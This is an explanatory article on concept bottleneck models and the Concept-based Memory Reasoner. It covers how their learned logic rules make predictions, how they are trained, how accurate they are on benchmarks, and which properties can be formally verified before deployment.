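# Learned rule memories in concept-based models, and what can be formally verified about them before deployment

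## What is a concept-based model, and why is its last step hard to check?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning system that first predicts human-readable yes/no attributes of its input, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those concepts. Given a photograph of a fruit, it might predict "yes" for both "red" and "round", then output "apple" based on those two values. An ordinary image classifier goes directly from the pixels to "apple", with no named intermediate values that a person could check.

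The best-known form is the concept bottleneck model, described in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Researchers had tried the same scheme on faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks that skip the concepts soon overtook those early versions in accuracy. A concept bottleneck model has the form $f(g(x))$. The concept encoder $g$ is a neural network that turns the raw input $x$ into concept values, and the task predictor $f$ turns those values into the final answer. The model is called a "bottleneck" because $f$ receives only the concept values.

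Training such a model takes examples that carry both concept labels and answers. Koh and colleagues used knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. They compared three ways of fitting the two functions. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and meets the encoder's mistakes only once the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder comes first and $f$ learns from its predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

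$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures the error in the answer $y$, $L_C$ measures the error in each concept $c$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. On the birds, the error rate was 24.0% with independent training and 19.9% with joint training, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knees the bottleneck cost nothing: the typical error on a four-level severity grade was 0.418 with joint training and 0.441 for the ordinary network.

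Whether the bottleneck lowers accuracy depends largely on whether the concepts contain the information the task needs. For example, if the only concepts are "red" and "round", no task predictor, however large, can tell apples from tomatoes. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes this limit on accuracy as a key downside of the design.

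The encoder's output for a concept is usually a probability, say 0.8 for "red". A model with hard concepts applies a threshold, typically 50%, and passes a 1 to the task predictor, while a model with soft concepts passes the 0.8. Soft concepts often raise accuracy, but the exact value can carry information about the image unrelated to redness. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call this problem leakage, as do others. Hard concepts also suit logic better because each one is either true or false.

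### Correcting a concept by hand

Because $f$ reads only the concepts, a person can overwrite one of them and have the model recompute its answer, which is called concept intervention. For example, a radiologist who sees that an apparent bone spur is an artefact of the x-ray can switch "bone spur" off and get a new severity grade. This changes a value inside the model and does not show what causes arthritis.

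Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist with a program that supplied true concept values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The benefit depends on the model's concepts matching the real ones. When the team set $\lambda$ so low that the concept labels had little effect on training, inserting the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

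Real users gain less from changing concepts than the simulation suggests. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants and models that used six concepts each. When telling two sparrow species apart, participants were right on 88% of the trials in which they changed at least one concept and 79% of the trials in which they changed none. They chose when to make changes, so the gap may overstate the effect. When the task was to spot fraudulent emails, with vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", changing concepts made no significant difference. In both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

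Intervention is a safeguard only while the model is in use, and someone has to carry it out for each input. A developer who wants assurance before deployment has to examine the task predictor itself.

### Three common task predictors

The simplest task predictor is a linear layer. It gives each concept a weight, adds up the weights of the concepts that are present, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a predictor is easy to check. Suppose the requirement is "never predict apple when blue is present". Switch blue on, then switch on every other concept with a positive weight and leave the rest off. This gives the highest score that any blue object can reach,

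$$s_{\max} = w_{\text{blue}} + \sum_{i \neq \text{blue}} \max(w_i, 0),$$

and if $s_{\max}$ does not exceed the threshold, no combination of concepts can break the requirement.

Many tasks, however, cannot be solved by comparing a weighted sum of the concepts to a threshold. In one standard exercise, the input is two images of handwritten digits, the concepts indicate which digit each image shows, and the task is to add the digits. The output "the sum is 1" must be yes for the pairs (0,1) and (1,0), and no for (0,0) and (1,1). Let $a_0, a_1$ be the weights for the first digit being 0 or 1, let $b_0, b_1$ be those for the second, and let $t$ be the threshold. The two yes cases require $a_0 + b_1 > t$ and $a_1 + b_0 > t$, so the sum of all four weights must exceed $2t$. The two no cases require $a_0 + b_0 \le t$ and $a_1 + b_1 \le t$, so the same sum must be at most $2t$, and no choice of weights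 and threshold can satisfy both conditions.

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, measured how much this lowers performance. They trained bottleneck models with different task predictors on hard concepts, and a network without concepts for comparison. The table gives some of their scores in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task predictor | Digit sums | Celebrity faces | Birds | Restaurant reviews |
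|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 0.0 | 49.0 | 50.6 | 45.2 |
| Decision tree | 96.7 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 83.2 |
| Multilayer network | 97.4 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 83.7 |
| Network without concepts | 83.3 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 |

The zero for digit sums overstates the failure, because an example counts as right only if every output for it is right. On the faces, all three task predictors stay near 50% because the set of concepts is incomplete, while the network that sees the whole image scores higher. The bird scores use a different measure, on which 50 means guessing, and they probably reflect the set-up as much as the last step. Debot and colleagues used ten species and fixed image features from an existing network. Koh and colleagues tuned their encoder on the bird photographs, and their model, which had a linear last step, named the right species out of 200 at least three times in four.

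A decision tree tests one concept at a time (is it red? if so, is it round?) until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Trees are also easy to check. The blue requirement holds if the path to every leaf marked "apple" goes through "blue: no". Trees can handle digit sums, as the table shows, but they are awkward to train. Neural networks learn by small adjustments along a gradient, and a tree has no gradient to pass back to the encoder, so Debot and colleagues had to fit their trees to the concept predictions of an already trained model. The usual method of growing a tree picks the most informative test at each step, which fails when no concept is informative by itself. Searching for the best possible tree avoids that failure, but the computation quickly becomes impractical.

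Trees can also be too small to classify every image well. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) fitted a tree to the 112 bird concepts, with up to eight tests in a row, and let it pass difficult images to an ordinary image classifier. The combination matched a bottleneck model with soft concepts, whose last step was a network of about 60,000 parameters, only when the tree classified 57% of the images and passed on the rest.

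The remaining option is a multilayer network, which many published models use as $f$. It trains together with the encoder and can represent any function of the concepts, but a person can print its 60,000 numbers and still not know whether it could ever classify a blue object as an apple. The accuracy argument for it may also be weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) plotted error against the size of the task predictor on a range of tasks. Networks were rarely the best compromise between the two, because much smaller formulas often did as well. However, when Koh and colleagues replaced the network in their knee model with a linear layer, accuracy before any intervention stayed about the same, but correcting concepts helped less, and they could not explain why.

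### Explaining one answer and describing all of them

A model is locally interpretable if a person can find out why it gave a particular answer to a particular input, and globally interpretable if a person can find out how it behaves on every input. A bottleneck model with a neural network as its last step is locally interpretable, because a person can switch "red" off for one photograph and see whether the model still answers "apple". But that test covers only one combination of concept values, so it doesn't show what happens when "round" is absent too, or when "blue" is present.

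Complexity theory makes this difference somewhat more precise. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) ranks types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. Under standard assumptions, linear models and trees are strictly easier to query than neural networks, but neither is clearly easier than the other. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) finds a similar difference for global explanations, which here are sets of features that suffice to determine the output. An efficient algorithm can find these sets for a tree, but finding them for a network requires repeated calls to a tool that needs far more computation, such as a neural network verifier.

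### Proving a property and measuring accuracy

Checking a readable task predictor takes only a little propositional logic, which treats "red", "round" and "apple" as statements that are either true or false. A literal is a statement or its negation, such as *red* or ¬*blue* ("not blue"). A conjunction joins literals with "and", written ∧, and is true only if all its parts are true. An implication *A* → *B* ("if *A*, then *B*") is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false. The requirement about blue apples is the implication *blue* → ¬*apple*. *A* ⇔ *B* means that *A* and *B* are always both true or both false.

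A truth assignment makes each statement true or false. One formula entails another if the second is true under every assignment that makes the first true. An assignment that makes the first true and the second false is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the entailment.

Suppose two task predictors use only "red" and "round". Predictor A follows the formula *apple* ⇔ *red* ∧ *round*. Predictor B follows *apple* ⇔ *round*, so it labels anything round an apple. The property to check is *apple* → *red*, which means that the model has predicted "red" for anything it labels an apple. The two concepts have four possible combinations, and each formula gives one answer for each combination. The last column shows how many photographs in an invented test set of 1,000 have each combination. The encoder predicts both concepts correctly for every photograph.

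| red | round | A: apple? | A: *apple* → *red* | B: apple? | B: *apple* → *red* | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | true | yes | true | 480 |
| true | false | no | true | no | true | 270 |
| false | true | no | true | yes | **false** | 0 |
| false | false | no | true | no | true | 250 |

For predictor A, the property is true in all four rows, which proves without any photographs that the formula entails it. For predictor B, the third row is a counterexample because B classifies any input with "round" on and "red" off as an apple. But the two predictors give the same answer for all 1,000 test photographs, so they must have the same accuracy. If one green ball got into the test set, B's accuracy would drop by about a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy weights each row by how often it appears in the test data, so a row that never appears has no effect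 on it, whereas a single row where the property is false rules out a proof, however rare that row is.

Verifying a rule does not replace testing. A predictor that never outputs "apple" satisfies *apple* → *red* in every row but is useless for recognising apples. Only testing can show how many real apples a model recognises, or how often the encoder gets "red" right.

Checking every combination of concept values works when there are few concepts, and Debot and colleagues checked their own models this way with a simple program. Twelve hard concepts give 4,096 combinations, and a computer can feed all of them to a neural network and inspect each answer. Their claim that a black-box task predictor rules out formal verification before deployment is therefore a bit too strong. But the 112 bird concepts give about 5 × 10³³ combinations, and soft concepts have no finite list of combinations. Verification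 then requires reasoning about the predictor's structure, and a short logical formula is much better suited to that than thousands of weights.

This is why a last step made of logic is attractive. Debot and colleagues propose the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), which learns a small set of readable rules and applies one of them to the concepts of each input. Neural networks still predict the concepts, and another neural network picks the rule. What can a developer prove about such a model before anyone uses it, and what remains outside the proof?

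## How does a memory of learned rules produce a prediction?

CMR stores its learned rules in a memory. For each input, a network called the rule selector assigns each rule a probability. The model evaluates every rule on the predicted concepts and averages the results, weighted by these probabilities. Debot and colleagues describe this as selecting one rule and applying it, which is nearly equivalent when one rule gets almost all of the probability.

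The CMR paper's example uses three concepts, "red", "square" and "table" (there is a table in the picture), and one answer, "apple". Suppose the memory for "apple" holds two rules, *red* ∧ ¬*square* and *table*. A rule in CMR does not have to define its answer, so the second rule is allowed even though it would be a poor definition of an apple.

### The form of a rule

Every rule is a conjunction, and it gives each concept one of three roles. A positive concept (P) must be true, a negative concept (N) must be false, and the rule ignores an irrelevant one (I). With the concepts in the order red, square, table, the rule *red* ∧ ¬*square* has the roles (P, N, I), and the rule *table* has the roles (I, I, P). If $r_i$ is the role of concept $c_i$ and there are $n_C$ concepts, the rule's answer $y$ is

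$$y \;\Leftrightarrow\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n_C} \Big[(r_i = I) \,\lor\, (r_i = P \land c_i) \,\lor\, (r_i = N \land \neg c_i)\Big].$$

The big ∧ joins one condition per concept, and ∨ means "or". An irrelevant concept always meets its condition, so a rule in which every concept is irrelevant, called the empty rule, returns yes for every input.

Each concept takes one of three roles in a rule, so there are 27 possible rules for three concepts and about 2.7 × 10⁵³ for the 112 bird concepts. The memory holds very few of these. Debot and colleagues allowed at most 3 rules per bird species, 5 per answer on the celebrity faces, 15 on the restaurant reviews and 20 on the digit sums. Each answer has its own rules and its own set of selector probabilities, so the design allows a model to answer yes to both "the sum is 3" and "the sum is 4".

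A single conjunction cannot express "or", but several rules together can. For example, the rules "the first digit is 0 and the second is 1" and "the first digit is 1 and the second is 0" together express "the sum is 1", which no linear layer can represent. The selector must also pick the right rule for each input. For the pair (0,1), the second rule is false, so the model wrongly answers no if the selector gives that rule most of the probability.

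### The probability model

CMR has four variables: the input $x$, the concept values $c$, the rule $r$ and the answer $y$. Debot and colleagues write the probability of the last three, given the input, as a product:

$$p(y, r, c \mid x) = p(y \mid c, r)\; p(r \mid x)\; p(c \mid x).$$

The factor $p(c \mid x)$ is the concept encoder. It treats the concepts as independent given the input, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. If the encoder gives 0.9 for "red", 0.2 for "square" and 0.1 for "table", the combination "red, not square, no table" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. Assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple, but the assumption can be false. For example, an encoder that gives 0.5 each for "bald" and "blond" implies a 25% chance that a person is both. For the handwritten digits, Debot and colleagues made the ten probabilities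 for each image add up to one, so at most one digit per image can pass a 50% threshold.

The factor $p(r \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible rule for this input. It has two parts,

$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{n_R} p(s \mid x)\, p(r \mid s),$$

where $s$ numbers the $n_R$ slots of the memory. The rule selector computes $p(s \mid x)$, the probability of using slot $s$ for this input. The other part, $p(r \mid s)$, describes which rule the slot contains, and it is the same for every input.

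The factor $p(y \mid c, r)$ is the logical evaluation of the rule. If the rule for "apple" is *red* ∧ ¬*square*, a red object that is not square gets probability 1 for "apple" and 0 for "not apple". This evaluation is deterministic and uses no neural network.

This factorisation makes CMR attractive because the answer depends on the image only through the concepts and the rule, and a person can read the rule. The main difficulty is that a network nobody can interpret chooses the rule directly from the image.

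### From stored numbers to a readable rule

Roles are hard to train with gradients because a concept is either positive in a rule or it isn't, with no values in between. During training, CMR therefore uses probabilities of roles. Each slot holds an embedding, a list of numbers (100 to 1,000 in the experiments) that have no individual meaning. A small decoder network turns the embedding into three probabilities for each concept, one per role, so the slot represents a distribution over all possible rules.

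Barbiero (2025), in the lecture *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, decodes one slot over three concepts:

| Role | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The roles of $c_2$ and $c_3$ in this slot are certain, but the role of $c_1$ is not. The slot stands for ¬$c_1$ ∧ $c_2$ with probability 0.6, for $c_2$ alone with probability 0.3, and for $c_1$ ∧ $c_2$ with probability 0.1.

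After training, CMR sets the probability of the most likely role for each concept to 1 and the other two to 0. Barbiero's slot becomes the single rule ¬$c_1$ ∧ $c_2$. This step can change an answer. When $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both present, the slot's value is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 before the step, because two of its three candidate rules are true, and 0 afterward. Debot and colleagues found that the role probabilities are typically close to 0 or 1 by the end of training, so the change is usually small. They also fixed the roles before testing, so their accuracy figures are for the same rules that a person would read and check.

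From this point on, a text file of the roles could replace the embeddings and the decoder. For the ten bird species, that file would have at most 30 rules. A developer can join the rules for one answer into a logical formula and check it before deployment.

The selector does not take the rules as input. It has one output per slot and, in effect, learns when to use each slot regardless of the rule stored there. If someone edits a slot's rule after training, the edit takes effect at once, but the selector continues to use that slot for the same images as before unless it is trained further.

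### Calculating the answer

When the model is in use, nobody knows the true concept values, so CMR has to average over the combinations that the encoder considers possible. Written out in full, the probability of "yes" is

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{n_R} p(s \mid x) \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^{n_C}} p(c \mid x)\; p\big(y=1 \mid c, r^{(s)}\big),$$

where $r^{(s)}$ is the fixed rule in slot $s$. The inner sum has $2^{n_C}$ terms, which is hopeless for 112 concepts. But the rules are conjunctions and the encoder treats the concepts as independent, so the sum collapses into a product with one factor per concept:

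$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{n_R} p(s \mid x) \prod_{i=1}^{n_C} \Big( \mathbb{1}[r_i^{(s)} = I] + \mathbb{1}[r_i^{(s)} = P]\; p(c_i \mid x) + \mathbb{1}[r_i^{(s)} = N]\; \big(1 - p(c_i \mid x)\big) \Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so exactly one of the three terms remains for each concept. An irrelevant concept contributes a factor of 1, a positive one its probability, and a negative one the probability that it is absent.

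The rule *red* ∧ ¬*square* shows why the shortcut works. It is true for two combinations, one without a table and one with, whose probabilities are 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072. These add up to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 because the two table probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, sum to 1. For one bird species with three rules, the product form needs 336 factors instead of about 1.6 × 10³⁴ terms.

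Suppose the selector gives the rule *red* ∧ ¬*square* a probability of 0.8 and the rule *table* a probability of 0.2. With hard concepts, each $p(c_i \mid x)$ in the formula is 0 or 1.

| Rule | Selector probability | Value with hard concepts (red 1, square 0, table 0) | Value with soft concepts (red 0.9, square 0.2, table 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *red* ∧ ¬*square* | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
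| *table* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Score for "apple"** | | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = **0.8** | 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.1 = **0.596** |

With a threshold of 50%, the answer is "apple" either way, but the two scores measure different things. With hard concepts, every rule is either true or false, and the score is the total probability that the selector gives to the true ones, so the 0.8 doesn't include uncertainty about whether the object is red. With soft concepts, the score of 0.596 combines uncertainty about the rule with uncertainty about the concepts, and a reader can't separate the two from the score alone.

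Soft concepts can also make a long rule fail when all its conditions are met. One rule that Debot and colleagues print for the sooty albatross requires 19 concepts to be present and the other 93 to be absent. If the encoder assigned a probability of 99% to each of these 112 conditions, the product would be 0.99¹¹² ≈ 0.32, and the model would wrongly reject a bird that meets them all. With hard concepts, the same bird gets a value of 1. Debot and colleagues used hard concepts in all their experiments, though the reason they gave was leakage.

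The averaging matters when the selector is unsure. If three rules have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the first is false, the score is 0.6. The answer is therefore yes, although the most probable rule alone would give no, and anyone who took that rule as the explanation would be misled. Debot and colleagues draw CMR as sampling a single rule, but they add that this is for clarity and that the model computes every probability exactly. If one rule has more than half of the probability and the concepts are hard, that rule alone determines the answer.

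Correcting a concept by hand works as it does in a bottleneck model, except that the correction does not change the selector's probabilities, which come from the image. If a person changes "table" from 0 to 1 in the example, both rules are true and the hard score rises from 0.8 to 1, but the selector's probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

### Why the selector gets the image

An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no good way to use information that the task needs but the concepts leave out. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in the Bottle?* that this information either gets lost or leaks through the concept values.

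In most of the CMR experiments, a few shared layers turn the input into an embedding that both the concept encoder and the selector receive, so the selector's output can depend on things in the image for which there is no concept. For the faces and birds, the input itself consists of features from an existing image network; for the reviews, it comes from a language model.

Debot and colleagues showed how this helps in a version of the digit task without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. The pairs (3,0) and (3,1) then produce the same concept values: a 3 in the first image and nothing in the second. Any task predictor that receives only hard concepts must give both pairs the same answer to "is the sum 4?". CMR learned one rule for this sum that requires a 3 and no other remaining digit, and another that requires two 2s. For (3,1), the selector can choose the first rule, which is true, so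 the model answers yes. For (3,0), it can choose the second, which is false, so the model answers no. Removing the two concepts lowered CMR's accuracy from 97% to 95%, while the accuracy of the bottleneck model with a multilayer network fell from 97% to 73%.

In the experiment with the full set of digit concepts, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the encoder's concept predictions, without the image, and it worked well. The answer then depends on the image only through those predictions. This is an option whenever the concept set is complete, but few sets are complete in practice.

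Because of the selector, a rule can be wrong for many inputs and still be useful. For example, a photograph of a bare brown table has "red" and "square" off and "table" on. If the model applied both rules, *red* ∧ ¬*square* and *table*, and answered yes whenever at least one was true, it would call the table an apple. With selector probabilities of 0.8 for the first rule and 0.2 for the second, the score is 0.2 and the answer is no. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025), which extends CMR to rules that predict concepts from other concepts, states that only the selected rule has to give the correct prediction. So the list of rules shows which conditions the model can apply, but it does not define "apple".

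*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* treats the selected rule as a sidechannel, a route by which information reaches the answer without passing through the concepts. CMR's sidechannel looks much narrower than the vector of numbers many other models use, since a choice among five rules conveys at most 2.3 bits, but a yes/no answer is only one bit. With three suitable rules, the selector could produce any answer to any input. The paper therefore calls CMR's last step interpretable as a function, because it consists of logic rules, but counts the selector's output as uninterpretable information, because no one has tied it to a human meaning.

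### How CMR differs from prototype models

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) groups CMR with prototype networks, which base an answer on learned typical examples. Both replace one complicated function with many simple ones, and a person has to understand only a few of them at a time. The paper compares this to a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which one. The comparison leaves out what turns the light on, which in CMR is the neural selector.

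CMR's rules are also meant to be prototypes, in a sense. The training objective rewards a rule for resembling the concept values of the positive examples that use it, so that a rule for the sooty albatross reads like a description of the bird. But Debot and colleagues describe two differences between CMR and other prototype models.

The prototypes in prototype-based models are usually images or parts of images. A user may see that the model rates a photograph as similar to a stored patch of pixels without knowing whether the similarity is due to colour, texture or shape. A CMR rule consists of named concepts, so a user can read what it requires, provided that the encoder's concepts match their names.

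CMR also differs from a prototype network in how it reaches an answer. A prototype network assigns a class by how close the input is to a prototype, whereas CMR evaluates the rule, regardless of resemblance. Suppose a bird meets 111 of the 112 conditions in the albatross rule. By a simple count of matching concepts, it is 99% similar to the prototype, and a similarity-based model would very likely accept it. But the rule is false for this bird, and with hard concepts its value is 0. This makes long rules brittle, since one encoder mistake is enough to make them false. It also makes the rules checkable, because a rule in which "blue" is negative cannot be true of a blue object, however red and round the object is.

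Logical evaluation also limits what the prototypes can describe. A rule that described a typical tomato would be true of tomatoes, and because a true rule produces a yes, the model would classify them as apples. So only positive cases can have useful prototypes, and CMR predicts no by giving most of the probability to rules that are false for the input and need not resemble it. For example, the memory for negative restaurant reviews includes rules that require the food to be good, bad and unmentioned all at once. No review can meet that condition, so the selector can use these rules whenever the answer should be no, but they don't explain why the answer is no.

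## How are the rules learned, and how accurate and sensible are they?

CMR learns its concept encoder, its rule selector and its rules together. Nobody writes the rules in advance or marks which rule fits which example. Training adjusts all the networks in small steps to raise the probability that the model gives to the concepts and answers in the data.

### The training objective

For an input $x$ with concept labels $\hat{c}$ and answer $\hat{y}$, Debot and colleagues show that the log-probability of the labels splits into two terms:

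$$\log p(\hat{y}, \hat{c} \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_C} \log p(c_i = \hat{c}_i \mid x) \;+\; \log \sum_{s=1}^{n_R} p(s \mid x)\, p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{c}, s).$$

The first term is the concept likelihood, which rises as the encoder gives more probability to the correct concept values. The second is a mixture likelihood, which is the average probability of the correct answer across the slots, weighted by the selector's probabilities.

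For example, the memory for "apple" might hold the rules *red* ∧ ¬*square* (selector probability 0.8) and *table* (0.2). A red apple with no table then contributes log 0.8 to the second term. Training can raise this by increasing the first rule's probability or by changing the second rule so that it is also true of the apple. For a red ball with no table, the correct answer is no, which has a probability of only 0.2. Training then has to make the selector use the *table* rule for such balls or change the first rule so that it is false for them.

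While the roles are still uncertain, $p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{c}, s)$ is a sum over every rule that slot $s$ might contain, which is far too many to go through one by one. But the roles of different concepts within a slot are independent, so the sum turns into a product:

$$p(y=1 \mid \hat{c}, s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n_C} \Big( p(r_i = I \mid s) + p(r_i = P \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = 1] + p(r_i = N \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = 0] \Big).$$

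Each rule has one such product, with one factor per concept, so the computation for each answer grows with the number of concepts times the number of rules. An extra concept adds one factor to each rule instead of tripling the number of terms. Training also needs no sum over combinations of concept values, because the concept labels are known.

As written, this objective trains the rules on the true concept labels, as in the independent training of a bottleneck model. For the faces, birds and reviews, Debot and colleagues instead trained the rules on the encoder's thresholded predictions, which makes the model more robust to the encoder's errors. A rule learned this way may describe what the encoder tends to predict for a bird more than what the bird looks like.

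### Why the rules resemble examples

Maximizing the likelihood alone does little to make CMR learn informative rules. If every apple that uses a slot is red, the slot's rule is true of all those apples whether "red" is positive or irrelevant. The two roles can give different results only for non-apples, and the selector can send those to another slot.

Debot and colleagues therefore add a regularisation term, an extra part of the objective that favours one kind of solution over others that fit the data equally well. For a positive example, it measures how closely the rule in a slot matches the example's concept values:

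$$p_{\text{reg}}(\hat{c} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n_C} \Big( 0.5\, p(r_i = I \mid s) + p(r_i = P \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = 1] + p(r_i = N \mid s)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = 0] \Big).$$

The only difference from the previous formula is that an irrelevant concept now contributes 0.5 instead of 1. With this term and a weight $\beta$, the second part of the objective becomes

$$\log \sum_{s=1}^{n_R} p(s \mid x)\; p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{c}, s)^{\beta}\; p_{\text{reg}}(\hat{c} \mid s)^{\hat{y}}.$$

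The exponent $\hat{y}$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, so rules are not trained to resemble negative examples. The table shows the effect on a single concept when $\beta$ is 1. In the middle columns, one positive example uses the slot, and it has the concept. In the last three columns, two positive examples use the slot, and only one of them has the concept.

| Role of the concept | One example: likelihood | Regularisation | Product | Two examples: likelihood | Regularisation | Product |
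|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | **0.25** |
| Half positive, half negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The likelihood and the regularisation are both needed to choose between roles. With one example, the positive and irrelevant roles have the same likelihood, so the choice depends on the regularisation, which favours the positive role. When two examples conflict, the regularisation is the same for the irrelevant role and the even split, but the likelihood is higher for the irrelevant role.

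The regularisation term also affects the selector because it is inside the sum over slots. When two rules are true of a positive example, the objective is higher if the selector uses the one that describes the example more fully. With twelve concepts, an empty rule has a regularisation value of 0.5¹², or 1/4,096, while a rule that matches all twelve has a value of 1.

The weight $\beta$ limits this pull. Debot and colleagues warn that if the regularisation dominates, CMR might learn rules that are useful only for answering yes. They add that a larger $\beta$ makes it easier for CMR to treat a concept as irrelevant if the encoder predicts it badly.

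The size of this effect follows from the formulas. Suppose that only positive examples use a slot, and that a concept is present in $k$ of them and absent in $m$. If $P$ is the probability of the positive role and the rest goes to the irrelevant one, the part of the objective that depends on $P$ is

$$k \log(1+P) + (\beta+1)\, m \log(1-P).$$

The concept keeps its positive role after training if the best $P$ exceeds 0.5, which happens when $k > 3(\beta+1)m$. Debot and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the digit sums, 3 for the birds, 4 for the reviews and 30 for the faces. A concept has to be present in about 77% of the positive examples that use the rule when $\beta$ is 0.1, 94% when it is 4 and 99% when it is 30. For a negative role, the concept has to be absent from the same percentages of examples. A rule can therefore be false for some of the examples it is supposed to represent, although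 the paper describes a relevant concept as fitting every example that uses the rule.

A bad start can also leave a slot unused, because a slot to which the selector gives almost no probability gets almost no training signal. Debot and colleagues reset the selector to random values every 10 passes through the data for the reviews and every 40 for the digit sums, and left the rules unchanged. The selector then has to relearn which slots to use, which makes it easier for training to leave a mediocre solution that small adjustments cannot improve.

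### Accuracy

Debot and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points, with hard concepts throughout. The table gives percentages with the standard error over the three runs. It compares CMR with the multilayer bottleneck model, the network without concepts and three other models. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A concept embedding model passes on a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single value, and the Deep Concept Reasoner produces a new rule for every input.

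| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums without concepts for 0 and 1 | Celebrity faces | Birds | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMR | 97.25 ± 0.24 | 94.65 ± 1.99 | 63.17 ± 1.13 | 60.07 ± 1.70 | 85.14 ± 0.43 |
| Multilayer bottleneck | 97.41 ± 0.55 | 72.51 ± 2.42 | 50.29 ± 0.60 | 55.83 ± 0.33 | 83.70 ± 0.30 |
| Boosted trees | 96.73 ± 0.39 | 76.54 ± 0.54 | 50.39 ± 0.24 | 62.97 ± 0.96 | 83.80 ± 0.01 |
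| Concept embedding model | 92.44 ± 0.26 | 92.94 ± 1.15 | 65.44 ± 0.25 | 57.03 ± 0.80 | 83.30 ± 1.59 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70 ± 1.21 | 92.24 ± 1.37 | 35.65 ± 1.53 | 50.00 ± 0.00 | 67.30 ± 0.93 |
| Network without concepts | 83.26 ± 8.71 | 83.26 ± 8.71 | 65.33 ± 0.60 | 64.07 ± 0.33 | 88.67 ± 0.19 |

On every dataset except the birds, an example counts as correct only if all its answers are right. For the faces, the three answers are "black hair", "wavy hair" and "male".

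Debot and colleagues conclude that CMR is at least about as accurate as its competitors, which is broadly fair. CMR has the highest score of any concept-based model on the reviews and on the digit sums with missing concepts, though its lead over the concept embedding model on those sums is within the error. The multilayer bottleneck matches CMR on the ordinary digit sums. The concept embedding model beats CMR by about two points on the faces, and boosted trees beat it by about three points on the birds. On a sixth task, classifying a coloured digit as odd or even, every model scored about 99%, and a plain decision tree beat CMR by 0.3 points.

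The network without concepts is a weak baseline for the digit sums because it had to learn to read digits from their sums alone, while the other models also had a label for every digit. When Debot and colleagues replaced CMR's digit predictions with the true digits, its accuracy rose from 97.25% to 100%, so its mistakes came from misread digits, not its rules. On the faces, birds and reviews, the network without concepts scores two to four points higher than CMR.

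Every model scores poorly on the birds. Each of the ten species appears in only about 0.5% of the photographs, so a model that always answered no would be right about 99.5% of the time. Instead of accuracy, Debot and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that the model scores a photograph of the species higher than a photograph of another bird. CMR scores about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

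The comparison on the birds may also favour CMR. Its training reduced the weight of negative examples to 0.005 to compensate for the rarity of each species, and the boosted trees gave positive examples a weight of 200. Debot and colleagues report no such correction for the other concept-based models, and the two models with a correction ranked first and second in that group. The Deep Concept Reasoner's score of exactly 50.00 in all three runs looks more like failed training than a measure of the design's ability. The linear layer's 45% on the reviews should also be read with caution, because its standard error is 30 points and the three runs must therefore have produced very different results.

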